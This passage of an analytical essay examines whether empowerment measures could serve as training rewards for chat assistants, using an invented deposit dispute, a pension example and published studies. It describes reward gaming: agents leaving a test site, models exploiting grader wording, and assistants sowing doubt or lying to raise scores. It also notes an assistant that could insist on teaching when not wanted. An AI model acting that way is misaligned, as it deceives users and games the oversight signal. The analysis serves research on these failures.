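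Asking a language model to rate empowerment would take less computation. Song and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and report that its ratings were 10 to 25 times the true values. But they asked for a score from 0 to 10 when the true averages were below 0.3 bits, so the test doesn't show whether the model could have ranked the states correctly.

### Empowerment and task success

Song and colleagues' main claim is that agents with more empowerment are better at tasks, even though the estimator is given no information about the tasks. They tested four models on WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites. On three of the four sites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94, where reward was higher for quicker successes. With four models and no ties, the only possible rank correlations are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on in steps of 0.2, so the calculation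 probably counted each model more than once.

On the fourth site, a shop, they found no relationship. They suggest that the shop tasks were hard because they required reasoning about prices, which more influence over the site doesn't help with. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. The link is also weaker if you look only at whether the agent succeeded. On the Reddit tasks, OpenAI's o3 succeeded 17% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 5%, but o3's estimated empowerment was slightly lower (0.39 bits versus 0.42).

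Two of the failures would matter if the score were used as a reward. In 43 of its 106 Reddit runs, Qwen2.5-32B left the copied site, mostly for the real Reddit. It saw many different pages there, and its clicks determined which ones, so its empowerment was about as high as that of o3 and GPT-4o-mini, although it did badly at the tasks.

The other failure came from τ-bench, in which models use software tools to handle customers' requests. On the airline tasks, the larger of the three Qwen models had more empowerment and more reward. On the retail tasks, the models completed only 3% to 7% of the tasks, and the smaller ones had more empowerment. The smaller models kept inventing invalid tool calls, which produced a variety of error messages, so their actions predicted well what appeared next. In both failures, the agents did influence what they saw, but not in a useful way.

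### Whose influence?

EELMA measures the model's influence, so a high score means the model controls what happens next. Song and colleagues add that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, which is most of the influence a model has in a conversation.

You could swap the roles, treating the user's messages as the actions and the model's replies as what follows. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's *plasticity* as the influence of its observations on its actions, and proves that when two agents observe only each other's actions, the empowerment of one equals the plasticity of the other. If Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's influence over Bob equals Bob's responsiveness to Alice. Swapping the roles would therefore measure how responsive the model is to the user.

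Maximising the assistant's influence over the user's replies would therefore reward it for swaying the user, while maximising the user's influence over the assistant's replies would reward it for being swayed. Abel and colleagues also prove that the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same period can't exceed a fixed limit. This limit depends on how many different messages are possible, so it is unlikely to matter for conversations in ordinary English.

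Even with the roles swapped, a designer has to decide what counts as an action. Ellis and colleagues used the next token. In a conversation, it could be the user's next message, but people rarely write the same message twice, so the estimator has to group similar messages. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi et al., 2026) groups them by function, such as thinking aloud or asking outright for a solution. The most important action may come after the user closes the chat, such as sending a letter or deciding not to.

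### The transcript as the later state

The easiest choice for the later state is the rest of the conversation. Companies that run chat models already have this data, and EELMA could process it with few changes.

An assistant can easily give users influence over a conversation without helping them. Suppose users ask one of 16 questions with equal probability. An assistant that answers each question correctly gives them 4 bits of influence over its reply. An assistant that repeats the question back, or shuffles the answers so that every question gets the wrong one, also gives them 4 bits. Strict empowerment would be even less informative, because users can type anything at any point, whatever the assistant has just written.

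Vague replies would raise the score, much as confusing code would for a coding assistant, because they lead people to ask many different follow-up questions. A complete answer, after which the user just says "thanks", would score close to zero.

Sample size also limits the measurement. McAllester (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proves that if a method makes no assumptions about the source of its data, the mutual information it can guarantee from N samples grows no faster than the logarithm of N. Squaring the number of conversations therefore only doubles the limit. A 20-word message might carry 100 bits, far more than any realistic number of conversations could confirm. An estimate above the limit could still be correct, but it would depend on assumptions about the data.

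Transcripts also don't show what happens to users after the conversation ends. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, reports only a "potential" for disempowerment and calls for user interviews and randomised trials.

### Circumstances as the later state

A designer could instead measure what happens to the user afterwards, such as whether they got the job or recovered their money. Conversations do affect what people do later. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes.

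Four possible outcomes carry at most 2 bits, so McAllester's limit is no longer a problem, but somebody has to find out which outcome occurred. In the seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot reported in *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), participants logged their meals daily and filled in a weekly mood questionnaire, but the chatbot still lost access to the meal data for a while. Outcomes are even harder to track over longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and tried to reach them again about a year later, but only 37% responded. An outcome that takes a year to observe would also be of little use for training like Cursor's, which needs new reactions every couple of hours.

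The result can also depend on how long after the conversation it is measured. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that a single session with a chatbot reduced people's distress, but that its advantage over the control condition was smaller after a month than after a week. Training an assistant on the one-week figure would reward some benefits that don't last.

Missing information about users can make them appear to have influence they lack. Suppose half of all tenants have photographs proving they left the flat clean, and mention the photographs in their first message. These tenants get their deposits back and the others don't, whatever the assistant writes. The first message then carries 1 bit of information about the outcome, even though sending it changed nothing. In a grid, the estimator can avoid this error by comparing different actions from the same state. Abel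 and colleagues similarly condition on earlier exchanges, but a conversation rarely includes all the relevant facts about a person's life.

One solution is to ask tenants at the start what they want and check later whether they got it. That would be simpler than estimating mutual information, but it measures success at a stated goal, and the appeal of empowerment was that it didn't require anyone to state their goal.

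An assistant could also raise this score without helping. For example, it could tell tenants who write "flat" to go to court and tenants who write "apartment" to give up. If they obeyed, their choice of word would determine what happened to them, and that would count as influence. If the score were based only on people who answered a follow-up survey, the assistant could also raise it by making those it had failed less likely to answer.

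### Knowledge and skills

The third choice is to look at what the user has learned. It makes more sense to count this knowledge as part of the user's starting point, and measure what they can then do on their own, than to substitute it for the later state in the formula. With that substitution, the score would measure how far users' actions determine what they learn, so an assistant that taught everyone the same valuable skill would score zero.

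Measuring a user's empowerment requires tests without the assistant. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests from randomised trials with 1,222 people. In one trial, participants solved fraction problems either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone.

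That comparison was somewhat unfair. The researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, but weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying GPT-5's answers. When the researchers repeated the trial with a pretest that everyone took unaided, the gap narrowed to 71% versus 77% but was still statistically significant.

Inferring what people know from the conversation itself would take much less effort, but the evidence on inferring related states is mixed. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes a system that predicts how a client's motivation will develop as they talk. It was right 61% of the time in the first few turns and 76% after the tenth, but many people leave a chat long before the tenth turn.

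A reward for unassisted performance would also favour some unhelpful behaviour. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, the group without an AI did better on the final problems than the group with one, so an assistant that refused to answer anything might have received a higher reward than GPT-5. An assistant could also raise its reward by turning every request into a lesson or by teaching only what the test covers.

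### A disputed deposit

Suppose a tenant in England has moved out, and the landlord wants to keep part of the deposit for cleaning and part for repainting. The tenant could accept both deductions, contest either one, or contest both.

Shelter's *How to dispute unfair deductions* advises tenants to write to the landlord and keep copies and proof of delivery. If the two sides can't agree, the scheme that protects the deposit offers a free dispute service. According to the government's guidance, *Tenancy deposit protection*, both sides have to agree to use the service, both provide evidence, and the decision is final. The Deposit Protection Service, which runs one of the schemes, explains that the landlord has to prove the claim. A tenant who doesn't know this may give up too soon.

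The assistant could help in three ways. It could write a finished letter that contests both deductions. It could draft a letter with the decisions marked, so that the tenant chooses which deductions to contest. Or it could explain the procedure and leave the tenant to write the letter. To compare these by effective empowerment, we need some assumptions, which are purely illustrative:

- Tenants are equally likely to want each of the four positions.
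- With the finished letter, tenants who want to accept both deductions don't send it, and everyone else does.
- With the marked draft, all tenants make the choice they want, and anyone contesting a deduction sends the letter.
- With the explanation, only 40% of those who want to contest something get round to writing. The rest end up accepting both deductions.
- In another dispute a year later, without the assistant, the share who get round to writing is 10% after the finished letter, 20% after the marked draft and 40% after the explanation.
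- In the chat, nine in ten tenants respond to the finished letter with "thanks" and one in ten asks for a change. The marked draft leads to one of four equally likely messages and the explanation to one of eight, and each message gets a different reply.

The table gives the tenant's influence in bits.

| Later state | Finished letter | Marked draft | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next reply in the chat | 0.47 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
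| Position in this dispute | 0.81 | 2.00 | 0.63 |
| Position in next year's dispute, without the assistant | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.63 |

The explanation ranks first in the chat because it leaves the tenant with questions, and first in next year's dispute because it leaves them with knowledge. It ranks last in this dispute because most tenants never write the letter. If 60% of them wrote it instead of 40%, the explanation would score 0.98 and overtake the finished letter. Measured after a single day, it might score close to zero, since hardly anyone would have written the letter by then.

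The horizon also determines how much the later dispute counts. If you add up the tenant's influence over this dispute and over later ones handled without the assistant, the explanation scores higher than the finished letter with just one later dispute. It scores higher than the marked draft only with at least five, which is more than most tenants will ever have. An assistant could combine the two by writing a marked draft whose notes explain that the landlord has to prove the claim, which would probably do well in both disputes.

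The assistant would have to teach correct information, though. Citizens Advice's *Getting your tenancy deposit back if you rent privately* says that most assured shorthold tenancies in England became assured tenancies on 1 May 2026. A model trained before then might confidently teach tenants the old categories, and a test that checked only whether the tenants wrote a letter would miss the mistake.

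The numbers don't measure money, which is what most tenants care about. Accepting both deductions counts as much as getting the whole deposit back. For a tenant who was always going to contest both, the finished letter is as good as the marked draft and takes less effort. An assistant could also mark three pointless choices of wording, which would add up to 3 bits to the tenant's influence over the text without improving their position in the dispute.

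If the assistant earned the score at every step, it would also be rewarded for keeping the dispute open, because the tenant has no more choices to make about the deposit once the dispute service makes its final decision. Du and colleagues' copilot hovered for the same reason when its bonus was too large.

### With and without the assistant

If next year's tenants can use the assistant again, each form of help scores the same as in this year's dispute, and the finished letter scores higher than the explanation both times. Without the assistant, the tenant who relied on finished letters has only 0.15 bits. An assistant can therefore increase what people can do with its help but reduce what they can do on their own, and a measure that assumes the assistant will always be available can't detect that loss.

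Within about 15 minutes, participants in Liu and colleagues' trials solved more problems than the control group while they had GPT-5, and fewer afterwards. If we apply Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power to the second trial, and suppose the chance of attaining each goal fell from 77% to 71%, the loss of power is 2 log₂(0.77/0.71), or 0.23 bits.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second trial, 61% of those with GPT-5 said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who played Connect Four or Othello with a chat assistant and then without it. Players tended to do better alone if the assistant had explained the position (a correlation of 0.23) and worse if it had told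 them the next move (−0.24). In both studies, people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with.

Heitzig and Potham's remedy is to make the assistant assume that it may break down at each step and do nothing from then on, so when it plans, it has to consider what people could do without it.

Suppose one assistant does everything itself, giving the user 3 bits of power while it works and 0 after it breaks down. Another teaches as it goes, giving 2 bits while it works and 1 afterwards. With Heitzig and Potham's penalty of 2^−I for a step at I bits, the costs per step are 1/8 and 1 for the first assistant and 1/4 and 1/2 for the second. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the totals are:

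| Assumed chance of breaking down at each step | Does everything | Teaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| 2% | 70.6 | 41.6 |

In this example, an assistant that expects never to break down would do everything itself, while one that assumes a 2% chance of breaking down at each step would teach the user. Teaching becomes the better choice once the assumed chance exceeds about 0.25%. Heitzig and Potham recommend assuming a chance higher than 1 minus the discount factor, which is 1% here, so that the assistant expects to break down within the period it is planning for.

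If the assistant also assumes that it may start working against people, it has a reason to leave them able to cope if it does, as well as if it becomes unavailable.

Teaching has a drawback, because the user has less power while the assistant is working. If the designer assumes a high rate of failure, the assistant could insist on teaching the procedure to a tenant who moves once in ten years and just wants the letter. Few people mind depending on a calculator for long division, but Heitzig and Potham's technique also doesn't help the designer determine which skills are worth keeping.

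The assistant would also need an estimate of what each user can do without it, which is the hardest of these quantities to learn from conversations. Developers could measure this by occasionally withholding the assistant from randomly chosen users, as Liu and colleagues did for three fraction problems. In a deposit dispute, this would leave some tenants without help they had come to rely on.

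## Would an empowerment reward tell good advice from manipulation?

All three kinds of help in the deposit dispute were honest. An assistant can also change what people do by lying to them, so an empowerment reward is safe in conversation only if lies score lower than good advice.

Suppose a user has to choose between two pension plans, A and B. Only one suits her, but she doesn't know which, so she picks each half the time. She picks the right plan 95% of the time if the assistant shows her true evidence, and the wrong plan 95% of the time if it tells her a convincing lie. The example and its figures are invented, and the scores come from applying the published definitions to them.

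| Measure | No advice | Truth | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Chance of getting the plan that suits her | 50% | 95% | 5% |

She can sign up for either plan whatever she has heard, so the number of options and her empowerment never change. Effective empowerment depends on what she does. Since she always gets the plan she picks, it equals the uncertainty about her choice once you know what the assistant told her:

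−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29

It makes no difference to this sum whether the 95% belongs to the right plan or the wrong one.

### A reward for sowing doubt

Effective empowerment penalises any advice that settles the user's decision. It also rewards making the user doubt, much as immediate choice rewards a helper for making a leader hesitate after she has decided. If the user already knows which of two plans suits her and would pick it 95% of the time, confusing her until she chose at random would raise her effective empowerment from 0.29 bits to 1 bit.

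The measure divides influence over the user's choice between her and her adviser. If A suits half of all users and B suits the other half, their choices carry 1 bit in total. Whether the message is the truth or the lie, it accounts for 0.71 bits of that and leaves 0.29 for the user. Abel and colleagues prove a similar limit on the sum of an agent's influence and its responsiveness. They add that the two may conflict less across different periods, so an agent could listen first and exert influence later.

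A supporter of effective empowerment could use that point, because the assistant's reward also covers later steps. Suppose the plan that suits the user gives her k more bits of influence later in life than the other plan would, without discounting. Measured relative to ending up in the wrong plan, telling the truth scores 0.29 + 0.95k and saying nothing scores 1 + 0.5k. Telling the truth scores higher only if k is above about 1.6, so an assistant that correctly predicted 1 extra bit from the right plan would keep quiet. Strict empowerment does better here because it gives the choice itself the same score in every case, so telling the truth scores higher whenever k is positive.

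Both measures can reward manipulation when the option that suits someone leaves them with less influence, as having a child might. If having a child reduces a couple's influence by k bits, strict empowerment rewards a lie that talks them out of it, however small k is. Effective empowerment rewards the lie more than saying nothing once k is above 1.6.

### Why the message must be part of the state

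These effective empowerment scores assume that the designer counts the assistant's message as part of the user's situation when the user makes a choice. If the designer leaves the message out, the result is very different.

Suppose the assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to recommend A or B, and the user always obeys. Someone who sees only her choices and their results will find that she picks each plan half the time and always gets the one she picked, so her actions seem to carry 1 bit of information. But anyone who has read the message already knows what she will do, so her actions add no information and her effective empowerment is 0. If the measure left out the message, the truth and the lie would also score 1 bit each, and complete obedience would score the same as complete control.

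The tenants with photographs also seemed to have influence they lacked, and conditioning on what happened earlier again corrects this. The estimator in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* conditions on the current state and the assistant's current action, which is enough in a video game where both players can see the whole kitchen. But in a conversation, the user may act on something she read ten messages ago, so the state has to include the whole exchange.

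The message can also disappear from the state by accident. Song and colleagues' estimator for text turns each observation into an embedding. If "take plan A" and "take plan B" had nearly the same embedding, the networks might not distinguish which one the user had read, and the estimator would again count her obedience as influence. The same would happen if she were following advice from a second assistant whose messages the first assistant never received.

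### What a message is worth

Decision theory has an older way to score advice, by how much better a person can choose after hearing it. If the right plan is worth 1 to the user and the wrong plan 0, her expected payoff is 0.5 without advice and 0.95 after true evidence, so the evidence is worth 0.45. By a classic theorem, this value, like option value, can't be negative for a single person who uses the information rationally. The lie lowers her expected payoff by 0.45, which seems to contradict the theorem.

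A result that David Blackwell published in 1953 explains this, and Bertschinger and Rauh (2014) summarise it in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*. One source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when you can reproduce the second by scrambling the output of the first. For example, if an adviser is right 90% of the time and you reverse one in four of its recommendations at random, you get an adviser that is right 70% of the time. Nobody who understands both advisers has a reason to prefer the second.

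If the adviser reversed every recommendation, it would be wrong 90% of the time, but the user could recover the original advice by reversing it again. Blackwell's criterion therefore ranks the original and reversed advice as equally informative. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) notes this equivalence for any two sources that differ only in how they label their outputs. A user who knows that her assistant always lies about pensions can choose the plan it advises against and do as well as if it were honest.

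The user in the example doesn't know that. Bertschinger and Rauh point out that to get the most from a source, a person has to know or estimate how its messages relate to the facts. Her estimate is wrong, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold for her.

This also limits a possible repair to strict empowerment. At the harbour, the passenger's empowerment rose when she read the board, because it was calculated from what she knew. Suppose the designer calculates it the same way here, with the outcome being whether the user gets a plan that suits her. The score is 0 before any advice, since both plans are equally likely to suit her. It rises to 1 bit if the assistant tells her the truth, but also if she hears a lie from an assistant that always lies, because the message still determines which plan is right. The repaired measure therefore counts information as empowering even when the user doesn't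 know how to interpret it.

*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* stresses that the amount of information isn't all that matters, so counting the bits in a message isn't enough either. Suppose a woman is allergic to one of four ingredients, each equally likely, and is deciding whether to eat something that contains the first but none of the others. Telling her whether the allergy is to one of the first two gives her 1 bit, but she may still not know whether the food is safe. Telling her whether it's to the first gives her only 0.81 bits on average, but she will always know.

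### Scoring what the user gets

A measure can distinguish the truth from the lie only if it includes the user's goal, her beliefs and the facts. If the designer assumes that the user knows which plan is right, the measure counts her as succeeding whatever the assistant tells her. Using the user's own opinion of her prospects doesn't help either, because she is as confident after the lie as after the truth. The measure has to compare the choice her beliefs lead her to make with the one that actually suits her.

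The result also depends on how her goals are described. If the possible goals are "get A" and "get B", she can attain either with certainty, so Heitzig and Potham's individual power is 1 bit whether she gets no advice, the truth or the lie. To distinguish these cases, the goal has to be "get the plan that suits me". Their axioms require the list of goals to cover every outcome, so it must also include getting the plan that doesn't suit her, which someone with correct information could attain just as reliably. With their recommended settings and no discount for delay, her power is −1 bit without advice, 0.85 bits after the truth and −7.64 bits after the lie.

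*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that share the user's goal completely but may know things she doesn't. In one example, an assistant installs software on a machine where error messages are off by default, and the installation fails half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. With the messages off, she can't tell whether the installation worked, so her best choice is not to run the experiment, for a value of 0. If the assistant turns the messages on, she runs it only when the installation has worked, for an average of 0.5. Because the assistant shares her goal, it does better by revealing its own failures, whereas training on people's approval can reward hiding them.

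An assistant that shares the user's goal may still hide information from her. In another example, the user chooses from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on her machine. If it can edit the list but can't speak to her, its best policy is to delete the versions that won't work. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate freely and without limit never needs to hide anything in this way. They expect the problem to persist in practice, because messages take time to read and people misunderstand them.

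In a third example, a user who makes mistakes is choosing between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual shows which is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. The user is noisily rational with β = 1, so she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With the manual, she picks the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average value of 3.86. With the summary, she treats the better setting as worth 4 and picks it 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93, so the assistant does better to withhold the manual.

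Under the same model of her mistakes, the assistant would get a higher reward by lying, a case that Emmons and colleagues don't consider. If it always told her that the better setting was worth 7, and she believed it, she would pick correctly 99.9% of the time and average almost 4. A measure of goal attainment would score this exaggeration above either honest answer. In the pension example, it would score invented evidence for the right plan above real evidence if the invented evidence persuaded 99% of users and the real evidence 95%. So a measure that refers to goals can reward useful lies, even though it penalises harmful ones.

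Emmons and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the user's beliefs are accurate on average. They show that a user who knows the assistant's policy can form such beliefs even when the assistant withholds information. For example, she would soon discount an assistant that described every choice as large. People who use chat models rarely know what policy training has produced, so this protection is weak in practice.

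### Misleading people about one another

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their own assistant might mislead people about each other to raise its score. Their 2025 paper gives an example with two people, each of whom can insist or give way. The table shows each person's chance of reaching their goal.

| | Second person insists | Second person gives way |
|---|---|---|
| First person insists | 17% each | First 100%, second 33% |
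| First person gives way | First 33%, second 100% | 75% each |

Each person does best by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do. If both have correct beliefs, one insists and the other gives way. But if the assistant convinces each that the other will insist, both give way, and each has a 75% chance.

Under Heitzig and Potham's formulas, with their suggested settings of ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the two people's combined power is −3.32 bits when their beliefs are correct and −1.83 bits when both are wrong. The lie therefore raises the assistant's score by about 1.5 bits. It helps the person who would otherwise have been the only one to give way, but it lowers the other person's chance from 100% to 75%.

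An honest assistant could get most of this gain by offering to toss a coin to decide who gives way. Each person would then have a 67% chance before the toss, and their combined power would be −2.17 bits, which is still lower than the score for the lie. The calculation also covers only a single occurrence. If the assistant told the same lie every time, the two people might discover it by talking to each other, and then neither would have a reason to believe the assistant about anything else.

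Heitzig and Potham are not sure this behaviour is a fault, since it occurs only when it increases people's combined power. That reasoning is weaker in a conversation, where most of an assistant's usefulness depends on people being able to believe what it says.

### Adding beliefs and rules

One possible repair is to have the assistant model the user's beliefs. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper includes a version of their measure in which people act on what they have observed instead of on the full state. However, it calculates a person's chance of success by averaging over the states that person considers possible. A user who wrongly trusts the assistant thinks she will probably succeed whether it lies or tells the truth, so both messages score equally well. The measure would have to predict her choice from her beliefs and judge the result using the assistant's best information.

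Predicting how people's beliefs will change is also hard. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tested language models on this, using data from 1,035 interactions between people and AI. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation, and they were systematically miscalibrated. A reward that relied on such predictions would often misjudge how a message had affected someone's beliefs.

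Another repair is to penalise false beliefs directly. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty that grows with the gap between what people expect of each other and what the assistant expects of them. This would discourage the lie to the two people and give the assistant a reason to share its own predictions. The penalty doesn't cover beliefs about pensions, but a designer could extend it to them.

Suppose the penalty is −log₂ of the probability that the user assigns to the right plan, and that this probability matches how often she picks it. The penalty is then 0.07 bits if the assistant tells the truth, 1 bit if it gives no advice and 4.32 bits if it lies. Suppose also that the designer multiplies the penalty by a weight and subtracts the result from effective empowerment. When the weight is above about 0.77, telling the truth scores higher than giving no advice, and the assistant no longer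 gains by making the user doubt the right plan.

In practice, the assistant's own opinion would have to stand in for the truth, so an assistant with outdated beliefs about tenancy law would be rewarded for convincing tenants of them. The penalty also doesn't depend on how the assistant persuades people, so frightening the user into the right belief would score as well as showing her the evidence.

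Human or automated graders could check users' beliefs against an outside source. The grading instructions in *Who's in Charge?* don't count an accurate claim as a distortion that took hold, however strongly the user believes it. When a user only replies "that makes sense", the grader must mark the case as unknown, because the reply may only be polite agreement. Graders can look up the rules of a pension plan, but whether the plan suits somebody may depend on their health, their family and when they hope to stop working.

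The remaining fix is to combine the reward with honesty rules. The principles in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, allow influence through evidence, demonstration and sound argument, but forbid emotional manipulation, exploiting cognitive biases and undisclosed nudging. The assistant must also help people form their own beliefs. Because such rules apply to the method of persuasion, they exclude useful lies as well as harmful ones. But they can't guarantee a small effect on people's beliefs. *The Hidden Puppet Master* reports that the manipulative tactics identified in existing frameworks don't correlate with how far people's beliefs move.

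Rules also work better with some rewards than with others. An assistant trained on effective empowerment could know that plan A was clearly better and still, without lying, give the user one true argument for each plan. If this left her choosing at random, the assistant would earn 1 bit instead of 0.29. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* asks for calibrated uncertainty, which arguably rules this out, although it also encourages presenting several perspectives, which might seem to permit it. The assistant would then have to follow the calibration rule even though breaking it would earn more reward. A reward for goal attainment already favours telling her that A is better, so the rules are needed mainly to stop the assistant from exaggerating.

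## Which training signals for user autonomy have been tried in dialogue?

The rewards in the pension example are hypothetical. No published work appears to have trained a chat model on an estimate of its user's empowerment. The closest work is still the code assistant of Ellis and colleagues, which learned from finished programs. Developers who want a chat model to protect people's autonomy have instead graded its replies or trained it to ask questions before it acts.

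### What people's ratings reward

*Who's in Charge?* uses data from Anthropic's chat model, Claude, to test whether ordinary preference training already protects users' autonomy, which would make a special signal for it unnecessary. The paper calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

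This definition has little in common with the formal measures. It concerns what happens to people within their circumstances, however few options they have. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see clearly or to act on their values, so someone who has GPS is no worse off for losing the ability to navigate by the stars. The definition doesn't cover a locked door, but it does cover the lie about pensions, which strict empowerment misses.

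The researchers had language models rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Transcripts rarely show what a user values, so most of the ratings measure the potential for disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, usually because Claude emphatically agreed with something the user already believed. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer. The overall rate of moderate or severe potential was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% in those about software development.

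Signs of actual harm were even rarer. In 0.048% of conversations the user had visibly adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chat to report how things turned out.

The ratings are rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases.

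The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The same was true when users had adopted false beliefs, but not when they had acted against their values. Signs of the latter often included regret, so users gave lower ratings when they had noticed the harm. The ratings don't establish whether users would have preferred a different reply, because they saw only one.

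### Testing a preference model

A preference model trained on such ratings might learn the same bias. To test this, the researchers generated 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 classified every reply as disempowering or not. The researchers then checked which replies a preference model picked from batches of increasing size.

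If half of the replies to a prompt are disempowering, a scorer that always ranks those replies lowest will select a disempowering reply from a batch of four only when all four are disempowering, which happens 1 time in 16. A scorer that always ranks them highest will select one 15 times in 16. A scorer whose rankings are unrelated to disempowerment will select one half the time, whatever the batch size.

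Anthropic's standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, behaved much like the indifferent scorer. *Who's in Charge?* concludes that ordinary preference training may not be enough to reduce disempowerment, and calls for preference models that explicitly include empowerment. The test used prompts chosen for their difficulty, and it picked the best of 32 replies, which changes a model's behaviour much less than a full run of reinforcement learning can.

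The classifier sometimes classified two replies with identical advice differently, only because one of them added a phrase such as "but you know best". This adds noise to the study, and the researchers warn that the true effects may be smaller than they measured. If the classifier supplied a training reward, a model could earn it by adding the phrase. The phrase wouldn't raise users' effective empowerment unless it changed what they did, but a grader that only reads the reply may reward it anyway.

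Models do exploit graders in this way. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large open-weight model, gives an example from training on factual questions. The first version of the reward distinguished confident answers from hedged ones, but the grader judged confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this. The developers replaced it with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

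Reflection AI also found that it could predict whether a habit would spread during training by looking at how common the habit was at the start and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. If a model already wrote "it's up to you" in some replies, training it with a grader that favoured the phrase would probably make the phrase more common.

### Scoring replies for autonomy

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 chat models on six kinds of behaviour they think support people's agency. They define agency as the capacity to shape your own future deliberately through action. This is close to the idea behind empowerment, which they cite as a reason to encourage learning. But the benchmark doesn't calculate how much influence a person has. OpenAI's o3 scores each reply out of 10, deducting points for faults. For example, a reply loses 7 points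 if it gives the full solution to a student who asked only for guidance.

| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
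| Defer important decisions | Leaves the decision to a user who has asked the model to make it | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer away | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

A single total would hide the models' different strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation. xAI's models did best where following the user's lead was enough and worst at deferring decisions and maintaining boundaries.

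The rule about important decisions has the same effect as a reward for effective empowerment, which favours keeping quiet about the better pension plan. Sturgeon and colleagues justify the rule by assuming that people shouldn't rely on current models for such decisions in a brief exchange, an assumption that weakens as models improve. A measure of goal attainment would instead let the answer depend on how often the assistant was right.

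To check o3's grading, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual raters' agreement with the average of the other raters was 0.32. o3 is therefore at least as consistent as the human raters, but the raters have no clear shared standard for it to learn. Sturgeon and colleagues say developers should not use the scores as optimisation targets.

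Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, did turn scores of this kind into an objective, for a model that gives emotional support. Their utility is

U = autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

Four small language models, trained on labelled examples, each score a reply from 1 to 5 on one of these qualities. The chat model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, writes five candidate replies, and the system sends the one with the highest U. When the user seems vulnerable, the chat model writes one of the five with less randomness.

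On 200 synthetic test dialogues, the average autonomy score U was 0.16 for the chat model after ordinary supervised tuning, 0.34 for a baseline trained by preference optimisation, and 0.41 for the full system, which picked the best of five replies. Only the preference-optimised baseline used U as a training signal, since its training pairs were ranked by U. It achieved 0.18 of the full system's 0.25 gain over the supervised model.

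Very little of the gain came from autonomy. The same four models picked the replies and judged the results, and reporting the highest of five scores will show an improvement even if the scores are mostly noise.

| Quality | Supervised tuning | Best of five | Contribution to the gain in U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3.791 | 3.811 | 0.020 |
| Dependency | 2.327 | 2.301 | 0.026 |
| Coercion | 2.053 | 1.891 | 0.203 |
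| Supportiveness | 3.615 | 3.615 | 0 |

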